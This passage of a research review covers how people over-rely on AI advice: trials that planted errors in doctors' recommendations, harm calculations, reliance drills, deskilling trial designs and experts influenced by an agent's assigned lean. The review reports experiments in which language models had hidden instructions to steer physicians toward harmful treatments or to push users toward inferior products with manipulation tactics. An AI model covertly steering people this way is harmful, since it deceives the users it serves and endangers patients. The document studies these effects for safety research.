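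Confidence was lower after the advice, and it fell further among people who rejected the advice. Switch counts and weight of advice would both miss this effect when people kept their answers but became less sure of them. This is probably the best reason to ask about confidence, since someone who has begun to doubt herself may follow the advice next time.

The results also suggest that confidence guides behaviour. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. People who knew when they were likely to be wrong therefore used advice more selectively, although the advice in this experiment was not worth following.

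This finding does not conflict with Shaw and Nave's. Their participants could ask the chatbot before settling on an answer, and most who did adopted its answer. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already chosen an answer, and the advice always contradicted it. People may well gain confidence when an AI supplies their answer and lose it when an AI contradicts an answer they already have. A researcher who studied only one of these situations could easily draw the wrong general conclusion about how AI affects confidence.

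To judge whether the loss of confidence was harmful, we need to know how accurate the participants were. If they had been overconfident, the drop would bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy, even though the estimate that caused it was fake. If their confidence had been about right, the estimate made them needlessly doubtful.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because every participant received advice. Some people may lose confidence simply because they answer the same question twice. The larger fall among people who rejected the advice may also have occurred because confident people were more likely to reject it and had further to fall. A group that made both predictions without seeing any advice would show how much of the drop came from the disagreement.

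## Over-reliance as a safety outcome: doctors given wrong AI advice

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI can harm a patient, even if the AI helps with most of her other cases. Medical researchers usually study this as automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues found that doctors who received some wrong recommendations from ChatGPT scored lower than doctors who received only sound ones (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). But the main outcome was an average score, and a hospital would need a different measure to estimate how many patients might be harmed.

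### Wrong recommendations in three cases out of six

The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers left the recommendations unmodified. For the other 22, they deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial's entry in a public register, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

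The primary outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. Three graders, who did not know which group a doctor was in, gave points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning (primary) | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
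| Final diagnosis (secondary) | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, listed both outcomes in April 2025, two months before the trial began. The researchers planned for 25 doctors in each group, which they calculated was enough to detect a difference of 8 points.

The scores are averages over all six cases, although the two groups received different advice on only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the second group would have scored about 85% for reasoning where the advice was sound and 62% where it was wrong.

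However, the trial can't show that wrong advice was worse than no advice. If doctors working without ChatGPT would also have scored 62%, then the errors didn't lower scores, and the second group only missed the help that the first group got from right answers. A third group without AI would have settled this, as one did in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment.

It is also unclear whether the doctors followed the advice because it came from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A hospital choosing between an AI and a second opinion from a colleague should therefore measure how often its doctors accept mistakes from each.

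### Counting harmful decisions

Researchers who test a drug report its serious side effects separately from its average benefit, because a drug that helps most patients may still be too dangerous to sell. Researchers who study AI advice could treat over-reliance the same way. They would count the harmful decisions doctors made by following wrong advice, give more weight to the worse ones, set a limit in advance, and publish the count even if average performance improved.

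Qazi and colleagues' score is a poor substitute for such a count. Doctors can lose points for leaving out evidence as well as for choosing the wrong diagnosis. They also lose the same number of points for a wrong diagnosis whether it would delay a prescription by a day or lead them to send home a patient who is having a heart attack.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) counted harmful decisions directly. They gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. An expert panel had agreed which options were correct and which were harmful. Each physician worked with the same language model under two sets of hidden instructions, one meant to steer the physician towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

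| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians who made a harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Barrit and colleagues counted harmful decisions separately from accuracy, which fell by 58 percentage points. Harmful decisions accounted for 47 of those points, and the other 11 were decisions the experts considered neither correct nor harmful. Measuring only accuracy would not have separated the harmful decisions from the rest. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the sabotaged model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Because the model was sabotaged, these figures don't measure how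 often an ordinary model misleads doctors.

Harmful decisions can differ greatly in severity, which a simple count does not capture. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI across the 25% threshold that separated low from high estimates. This corrected 29 mistakes but made 38 correct assessments wrong. The experts followed the AI into error about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. The effect of time pressure is uncertain, because there were so few cases that the researchers reported only descriptive figures.

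Showing that a system meets a strict safety limit takes many cases. Suppose a hospital will tolerate one seriously harmful accepted error in 1,000 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 cases for this chance to fall to 5%. Qazi and colleagues' trial produced 264 diagnoses. Even if none had been seriously harmful, the true rate could still have been a little over 1%, more than ten times the hospital's limit.

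Researchers need to report the harmful cases separately because an average can hide them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered about 16 questions each, both alone and with a language model. Their accuracy was 70.8% alone and 82.6% with the model. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. This share (the RSR) was 92% when the model's advice had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one. Physicians also accepted more of the model's right corrections when these came with a citation (77%) than when they didn't (34%). If most of the advice is right, citations could therefore raise average accuracy while making the model's mistakes much more dangerous. Advice with citations may also have differed in other ways, though, so the citations may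 not explain the whole difference.

### When over-reliance rises and harm falls

The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's errors that users accept, so it is a poor measure of harm unless we also know how often the AI errs. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and users accept 60% of its errors. They then accept wrong advice in 6 of every 100 cases. Suppose a better AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, but its users have come to trust it and accept 80% of its errors. They accept wrong advice in only 1.6 of every 100 cases. The harm is almost three quarters lower with the better AI, even though the over-reliance rate is a third higher.

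Users can also do harm by rejecting good advice. If e is the AI's error rate, a the share of errors that users accept, and r the share of right advice that they reject, then

expected harm per case = e × a × (harm of an accepted error) + (1 − e) × r × (harm of rejected good advice)

Suppose users reject 10% of the first AI's correct recommendations and 5% of the second's. The designers of the second AI then add a warning. With the warning, users accept 50% of its wrong recommendations instead of 80%, but they reject 7% of its correct ones instead of 5%.

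| Per 100 cases | First AI | Second AI | Second AI with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Right advice rejected | 9.0 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Total | 15.0 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

Per 100 cases, the warning stops users from accepting 0.6 errors but causes them to reject about two more correct recommendations. It would be worth having only if accepting an error did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That may be true when the error is a drug overdose, but probably not when the choice is between two similar antibiotics. Warnings become harder to justify as an AI improves, because users have fewer errors to catch and more good advice that they might wrongly reject.

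The calculation includes mistakes that some users would have made without the AI, so not every accepted error is harm that the AI caused. It also leaves out severity. The few errors that remain in a better AI may be more serious, and if each did five times as much damage as one of the original errors, the 1.6 cases would count as 8, compared with the original 6.

People may also use a better AI more often. If doctors consulted the old AI on 100 cases and consult the new one on 1,000, they will accept 16 errors instead of 6. To tell whether patients are worse off, we would need to know how often doctors got the other 900 cases wrong without AI.

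### Inserting errors on purpose

Researchers add errors to the AI's advice because they would otherwise have too few to study. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the 22 doctors given flawed advice made 66 diagnoses with it. If the AI had erred naturally in 2% of cases, the researchers would have needed 3,300 diagnoses, or 150 from each doctor, to get 66 made with flawed advice.

The disadvantage is that frequent errors can change how carefully people check. A doctor who catches an obvious mistake in her second case may scrutinise the other four, which she might not do with a tool that had been right for months. The trial would then underestimate how often she accepts errors in ordinary work.

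A study can make participants less suspicious of wrong advice by giving them correct advice first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Even after ten correct suggestions, 12 errors in 40 cases might make an attentive radiologist suspicious.

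Inserted errors may also differ from an AI's natural errors, which often occur on difficult cases that doctors may get wrong too. An experimenter can insert an error into an easy case, which the doctor would probably have got right alone. Accepting that error does more damage than accepting a natural one, but the doctor is also more likely to notice it. Researchers could use an AI's real mistakes instead, though finding them would take longer.

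A high error rate can also make a remedy look more effective than it is, as it could in Yan's experiment with trainee teachers. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which were wrong for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

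Suppose the display raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases but lowered them by 4.8 on the sound ones, because some doctors doubted good advice. With equal numbers of each, the average gain would be exactly 7.6 points. If only 10% of the recommendations were wrong, the same display would lower the average by 2.3 points. The real effects may have been quite different, but ruling out this possibility would require separate results for flawed and sound cases, not just the overall score.

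Researchers could also test whether the error rate affects the share of errors users accept, by randomly assigning groups to advice that is wrong in 5%, 20% or 50% of cases. If the share is about the same in every group, researchers can reasonably multiply it by the error rate expected in practice to estimate how often users will accept wrong advice. If users accept a larger share when errors are rare, a trial with many errors will understate the danger of each one. Studying how people check advice after months of use still requires a trial longer than a single session.

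### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the calculations so far, errors were accidents. An AI can also give bad advice because whoever runs it profits from the result, and people may find such advice harder to resist because the AI argues for it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this with 233 people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in September 2026.

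Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every situation had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be best. For purchases, the three inferior options were a product that did not exist, one that went over budget for unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

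The researchers built three advisers from GPT-4o. The first had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular inferior option. It received 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 if the user chose a different inferior option and none if the user chose the best. The third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the published paper, reports that the hidden goal raised the odds of people preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight times. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. Adding manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the shift.

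| Called the adviser helpful | Purchases | Personal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden goal | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

Ratings fell in most of the comparisons, but a company that required only 75% satisfaction would have approved all three advisers. With personal problems, users rated the adviser with only a hidden goal almost as highly as the neutral one. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of participants with the second adviser and 28.9% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. A direct question might have revealed more suspicion or prompted it.

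Participants rated hypothetical options, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have spent their own money. In the 2025 version, Sabour and colleagues also treated all switches to inferior options as equally harmful. Paying for a tracker that doesn't exist is worse than paying for one with too many features, so a safety outcome would need to give it more weight.

### Protecting participants and patients

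The doctors in these medical experiments worked on fictitious or anonymised cases, so no patient received treatment based on the bad advice. The doctors could still learn something false from it, which is a particular concern because they might later apply a mistaken rule to a real patient.

Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions or were receiving treatment for them. After the study, they told participants its purpose and the best option in each scenario. The screening was sensible, but it probably removed some of the people a manipulative adviser could influence most, so the effect might be larger in the general public.

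A debriefing may not undo the influence of bad advice. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people, in which biased writing suggestions shifted participants' views on topics such as the death penalty. Neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards prevented the shift. A false diagnosis may be easier to correct than an opinion, because the experimenter can point to the right answer. Still, researchers who give doctors wrong advice could check whether the debriefing worked by retesting them on the cases where the advice was wrong.

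### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose reliance drills, in which an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI's output and watches whether the employee notices. They compare this to the fake scam emails that many companies send to test their staff.

In Hunter and colleagues' main example, doctors at a hospital use an AI to draft replies to patients. The organisers of a drill first choose what kind of mistake to plant in a draft, such as a small piece of false medical information that could affect a patient's health, and then assess the risks. The email system could block any message sent during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply. Perhaps one draft in a thousand would contain a planted mistake. After each drill, the organisers would check for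 unintended harm and explain the exercise. A doctor who missed the mistake would get a warning at first, and training if the problem continued. For work where even a brief deception would be too dangerous, such as commanding nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

If one draft in a thousand were a drill, the error rate that doctors experience would barely change, which avoids the main weakness of short experiments. But each doctor would see too few drills to measure her performance precisely, so drills are better suited to evaluating a system than to disciplining its users. A doctor who handles 50 emails a day for 240 days would face 12 drills a year. If she missed three, the 95% interval for her true miss rate would run from about 5% to 57%. A hospital with 200 such doctors would collect 2,400 results a year, enough to compare departments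 or check whether a new interface had made things worse.

An employee can also pass every drill by rejecting everything the AI produces. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could make people too sceptical, and suggest using the debriefings to prevent this. Also recording how often employees reject sound drafts would be a more reliable safeguard. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial that could detect the problem. At least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. If students who had done drills did worse overall than those with ordinary AI help, the drills might have made them reject too much good advice.

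The paper defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. This is hard to apply to a single drill because nobody knows what the doctor would have written without the AI draft. In the email example, the paper assumes that doctors normally give accurate information, which seems fair for routine questions but less so for a rare disease that the doctor has never treated.

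### Article 14 and the laboratories' safety tests

Hunter and colleagues expect regulation to give organisations a reason to run drills. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced" and can disregard or override that output. The article does not limit how many errors overseers may accept or prescribe a test of whether they catch them.

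Knowing that AI can be wrong may not do much to protect doctors from over-reliance. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, but they still did worse when some of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and border control, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative may fall outside the high-risk rules if its maker doesn't offer it for medical use.

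AI laboratories publish their own safety tests, but these tend to examine the model's answers rather than what users do with them. OpenAI's August 2025 report on the safety of GPT-5 covers how often the model makes factual errors and whether it flatters users by agreeing with them. In an addendum that October, OpenAI also scored whether the model's replies encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance. This differs from accepting wrong advice, since a person can depend on a chatbot for company without believing its medical claims. In the harm calculation, factual error rates help to estimate e, but estimating a and r requires experiments with users.

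Lowering a model's error rate is a good way to reduce harm, and laboratories control it more than they control their users' habits, but a change that makes a model more accurate could also make its remaining mistakes more convincing. To check, a laboratory could show people real mistakes from the old and new models and compare how many they accept. The results might not apply to every hospital, because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

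## Reliance that changes with use: a 2026 proposal for longer trials

A doctor may check an AI's advice carefully in her first week with it and hardly at all six months later. Or she may tire of its false alarms and start ignoring it. Averaging all her decisions would hide either change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose separately measuring an AI's initial effect on people's decisions, its effect after long use, and how people perform after it is removed.

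Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, nearly all randomised, published between January 2023 and June 2026. Medicine accounted for 149 of them. Every trial had participants who used the algorithm more than once, but in only 51 (19%) did the researchers examine whether its effect changed with use or lingered after they removed it. The count is approximate because Wang and Baiocchi used an AI tool, Elicit, to find the papers and extract the data, and when Wang checked its work she corrected 36 of its entries on this question alone.

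### Four effects at the same moment

Imagine doctors who judge whether scans show a fracture. Their accuracy on the 200th scan depends on whether they have AI advice for that scan and whether they had it for the first 199.

| | No AI on scan 200 | AI on scan 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI on scans 1–199 | 70% | 78% |
| AI on scans 1–199 | 65% | 74% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four estimands, the exact quantities an experiment should estimate. Y(past, now) is the average accuracy, with past and now each set to 1 for AI or 0 for no AI.

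- The global effect compares constant use with no use: τ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 74 − 70 = +4 points.
- The immediate effect is the effect of getting AI for the first time: δ = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 78 − 70 = +8.
- The habituation effect compares long-time users with first-time users: Δ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 74 − 78 = −4.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it: λ = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 65 − 70 = −5.

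The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because Y(0, 1) cancels out:

δ + Δ = [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] = τ

A hospital that knew only the global effect would correctly conclude that its doctors do better with the AI, but would not know that the benefit had halved, or that when the system fails, its doctors would do worse than if they had never used it. Assuming the four figures don't change with how often the system fails, the AI would do more harm than good if it were unavailable for more than four in nine scans.

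All four effects compare people at the same point in the trial, since doctors may improve with practice whether or not they have AI. If the AI added 10 points on the first scan and only 4 on the 200th, the difference would have two parts:

τ₂₀₀ − τ₁ = (δ₂₀₀ − δ₁) + Δ₂₀₀ = (8 − 10) + (−4) = −6

Two of the six points would be unrelated to using the AI. Perhaps the doctors had become better at reading scans, which left less for the AI to add.

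If the AI worsens people's decisions at first but improves them later, Wang and Baiocchi recommend a training period before anyone uses it on real patients. The opposite pattern, which these doctors showed, is harder to interpret. Here are two ways accuracy could fall from 78% to 74% if the AI is right on 80% of scans.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
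| First use | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Long use, with less checking | 85% | 70% | 74% |
| Long use, with more advice ignored | 75% | 30% | 74% |

The habituation effect is −4 in both cases, but they need opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing participants to find out which case occurred. Counting over-reliance and under-reliance separately at each stage would show this more directly.

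### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, researchers need people with different histories at the same moment. Hospitals already run "stepped wedge" trials, in which groups start a treatment at different times. Basse, Ding and Toulis developed a version for treatments whose effects wear off with repetition, such as promotional mail that people learn to ignore (*Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, 2019). Wang and Baiocchi add a second wedge of groups that begin with the AI and lose it at different times. In a trial with four periods, researchers randomly assign people to eight groups.

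| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Start at 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start at 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start at 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop at 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop at 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop at 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Never | – | – | – | – |

In period 3, the "Always" and "Stop at 4" groups have both used the AI throughout, so the researchers can pool them. They can also pool "Never" with "Start at 4", since neither group has used the AI yet. The global effect is the difference between these two pools. Comparing "Start at 3" with the no-AI pool gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with the constant-use pool gives the habituation effect. Comparing "Stop at 3" with the no-AI pool gives the skilling effect.

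Wang and Baiocchi also work out how many people to put in each group. Their solution is "minimax", meaning it minimizes the total expected error in the worst case. With 100 people and four periods, their formula puts about 18 in "Never", 15 in "Always", 12 to 15 in each group that starts late and 9 to 11 in each group that stops early.

### Why not toss a coin for every case?

It is simpler to decide at random, case by case, whether to show the AI's advice. Researchers randomised individual decisions in 52 of the 274 trials. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss an earlier example from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers but not for those with odd ones. They argue that a judge who sees scores in only some cases might ignore them all to be consistent, even if she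 would have used them had she seen one in every case. The researchers who ran the trial found no evidence that decisions affected later ones, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak.

A coin toss gives each person about half the exposure they would have in ordinary use, so habits develop only partly. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting bias for three simple models of behaviour. In the first, automation bias grows, so people agree with the AI more as they use it, whether it is right or wrong. In the second, people develop alert fatigue and agree less as they see more of its mistakes. In the third, they gradually become calibrated, following more of its right advice and less of its wrong advice.

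If an AI is right 80% of the time and raises agreement by 10 percentage points on first use, the first model predicts that long, constant use will add another 20 points of agreement. The second predicts that it will remove 5 points. The third predicts that it will add 20 points when the AI is right and remove 20 when it is wrong.

| | True global effect after long use | Coin-toss estimate |
|---|---|---|
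| Growing automation bias | +18 points | +12 |
| Growing alert fatigue | +3 | +4.5 |
| Gradual calibration | +26 | +16 |

Growing automation bias increases accuracy here because the AI is usually right, as it was for Chloe. But the doctor also accepts more of the AI's mistakes, so a trial that treats over-reliance as a safety outcome needs to estimate these effects on harmful errors as well as accuracy.

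In these three models, using the AI doesn't affect unaided decisions. If it does, the coin toss can mislead in another way. Suppose that seeing advice on half the scans changed the fracture doctors as much as constant use did. They would get 74% right with the AI and 65% without it, so the AI's measured benefit would be nine points instead of four, because the doctors had become worse at reading scans on their own.

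### The cost in precision

The double wedge removes this bias, but its estimates are noisier because it compares different people, whose abilities vary, whereas a coin-toss design compares each person's cases with and without AI. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs and compared their root mean squared error, which combines bias with random error. The table shows roughly how many participants a trial needed before the double wedge gave the more accurate estimate of the average global effect. The table's coefficient sets how strongly past use affects agreement with the AI. At 0.20, long use can change agreement by up to 20 percentage points.

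| Size of coefficient | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,678 | never in the simulations | 1,247 |
| 0.10 | 833 | never in the simulations | 260 |
| 0.20 | 175 | 5,827 | at every size tested |

The median trial in their review had 89 participants. If researchers wanted only the average global effect, the coin toss would be the better choice for most trials of that size, despite its bias. But they could also give some people the AI throughout and others none, as 124 of the trials did. Like the double wedge, this avoids the bias, and every participant contributes to the estimate. In the double wedge with 100 people, only the 33 in "Always" and "Never" still contribute to it by period 4.

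The double wedge is therefore worth using mainly when researchers want to measure the habituation and skilling effects, which requires large samples. If each person made one decision per period, a trial would need about 10,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the fracture doctors' five-point loss of skill in period 4. Researchers who need the effects only at the end of the trial could use four of the groups: "Always", "Never", "Start at 4" and "Stop at 4". With groups of equal size, about 5,500 people would be enough. Recording many decisions per person in the last period would reduce both numbers considerably.

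### Loss of skill as an outcome

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured a skilling effect within a single session of about 15 minutes. In their second experiment, some participants worked through 11 fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant and others without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had used the assistant solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others.

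In their first experiment, the gap had been much larger, at 57% against 74%. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the assistant could pass this test without being able to do fractions, so it removed more weak participants from the unaided group. For the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before anyone had the assistant.

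Even the smaller gap may not show a loss of skill. Participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, and some may have stopped trying once the assistant was removed. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. The second experiment found a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance.

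The comparison with people who never had AI matters because improvement from practice can hide harm to skill from the AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI. Those who could buy the cheapest hints placed 1.32 more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the start. This before-and-after comparison alone would suggest that the AI had done no harm, but people with no access to hints improved by 1.95, so the estimated skilling effect is −0.63. The evidence for this effect is weak because the difference did not reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

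The best-known evidence from medicine lacks such a comparison. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for bowel growths that can become cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to this finding: the patients differed between the two periods, and other measures, such as the number of growths found per examination, did not fall significantly.

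If the fall was real, it would also make the AI look six percentage points better in a comparison of examinations done with and without AI after its introduction, because the baseline would be 22.4% instead of 28.4%.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. They found no significant change in unaided detection of larger polyps between the first phase and the last. This does not rule out a decline, since the 95% interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors might have been expected to improve over the many months of the study, so a flat result could mean that they learned less than they would have without AI. The study had no group without AI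 to test this.

Researchers can also use unaided performance to choose between designs. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment with 704 people. Participants practised fractions with an assistant that gave full answers only on request. Those who saw feedback on how much help they had requested, and what this meant for their learning, requested fewer answers and had 1.5 times the odds of success on a later test without AI. Awarding more points for answers reached with less help had no detectable effect. Measuring only success during practice would not have shown which design helped people learn.

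### Chatbots, updates and single sessions

Wang and Baiocchi limit their framework to an algorithm that stays the same throughout the trial and gives one recommendation for each discrete decision. Many chatbots and agents don't meet these conditions. A doctor can ask a chatbot follow-up questions, it may adapt to her over time, and its maker may replace the model halfway through a trial. If that happened, comparing constant users with people who never had AI would still show the benefit of whichever version was running at the time, but the habituation effect would mix experience of the new version with habits learned on the old one.

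The framework also assumes that participants don't influence one another. But doctors in the same hospital talk, and one doctor's story about a missed fracture could change how a colleague in another group treats the AI. Researchers can deal with this by assigning whole hospitals to groups, though they would then need many hospitals.

Most studies of AI advice still last a single session. By randomly assigning people to two interfaces, researchers can show which one helps new users more, or which leads them to accept more errors. With a final set of unaided cases and a group that never had AI, they can also detect a short-term skilling effect, as Liu and colleagues did, but they can't assume that either result will last for months. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, an experiment with 87 people, participants seemed to give an algorithm's forecasts more weight as the session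 went on, so even an average over one session may combine different levels of reliance.

In a two-stage protocol, advice on earlier cases can also affect participants' first answers on later ones. Participants may learn from the advice, or stop thinking hard about an answer they expect to revise. Either would change RAIR and RSR, which depend on which first answers were wrong. Researchers can check for this by giving the same cases to a group that never sees advice.

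## Decisions with no single right answer: experts working with an AI agent

Researchers can compute accuracy, over-reliance, RAIR and calibration only if they know the right answer to each case. In much professional work there isn't one. A statistician who evaluates a training scheme has to decide how to measure success and whose results to count, and two competent statisticians may decide differently without either being wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) measured how far experts follow an AI on decisions like these by giving an AI agent randomly chosen preferences and checking whether the experts' choices changed with them. On the technical decisions, the experts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

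Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a study of experts working with the company's own agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs computer code. The paper describes the common assumption behind the study, that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

### Five choices about a farm programme

The 50 participants practised causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate the effect of an action. *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that all of them had passed a test of the subject and that 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience. They analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative, where about 40% of the members had signed up for an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. It set a threshold of about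 a 3% to 4% rise in productivity but did not say how to measure productivity.

Each participant faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with their options.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare farms directly, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
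| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members | 81% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue | see below |

These choices can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the service raises a farm's crop by 4% but its costs by 6%. Yield per hectare rises by 4%, but yield per dollar falls by about 2%. Or suppose enrolled farms gain 5% and the others would gain 1%. The enrolled farms meet the board's threshold, but the average for all members is 2.6% (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1), which doesn't.

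For each participant and each decision, a virtual coin flip set which option the agent would favour, which Herdağdelen and colleagues call the agent's lean. Hidden instructions told the agent to bring up the decision when the analysis reached it and to make the strongest honest case for its assigned option. They forbade it to invent data or hide unfavourable results, but allowed it to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

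### How a coin flip replaces the right answer

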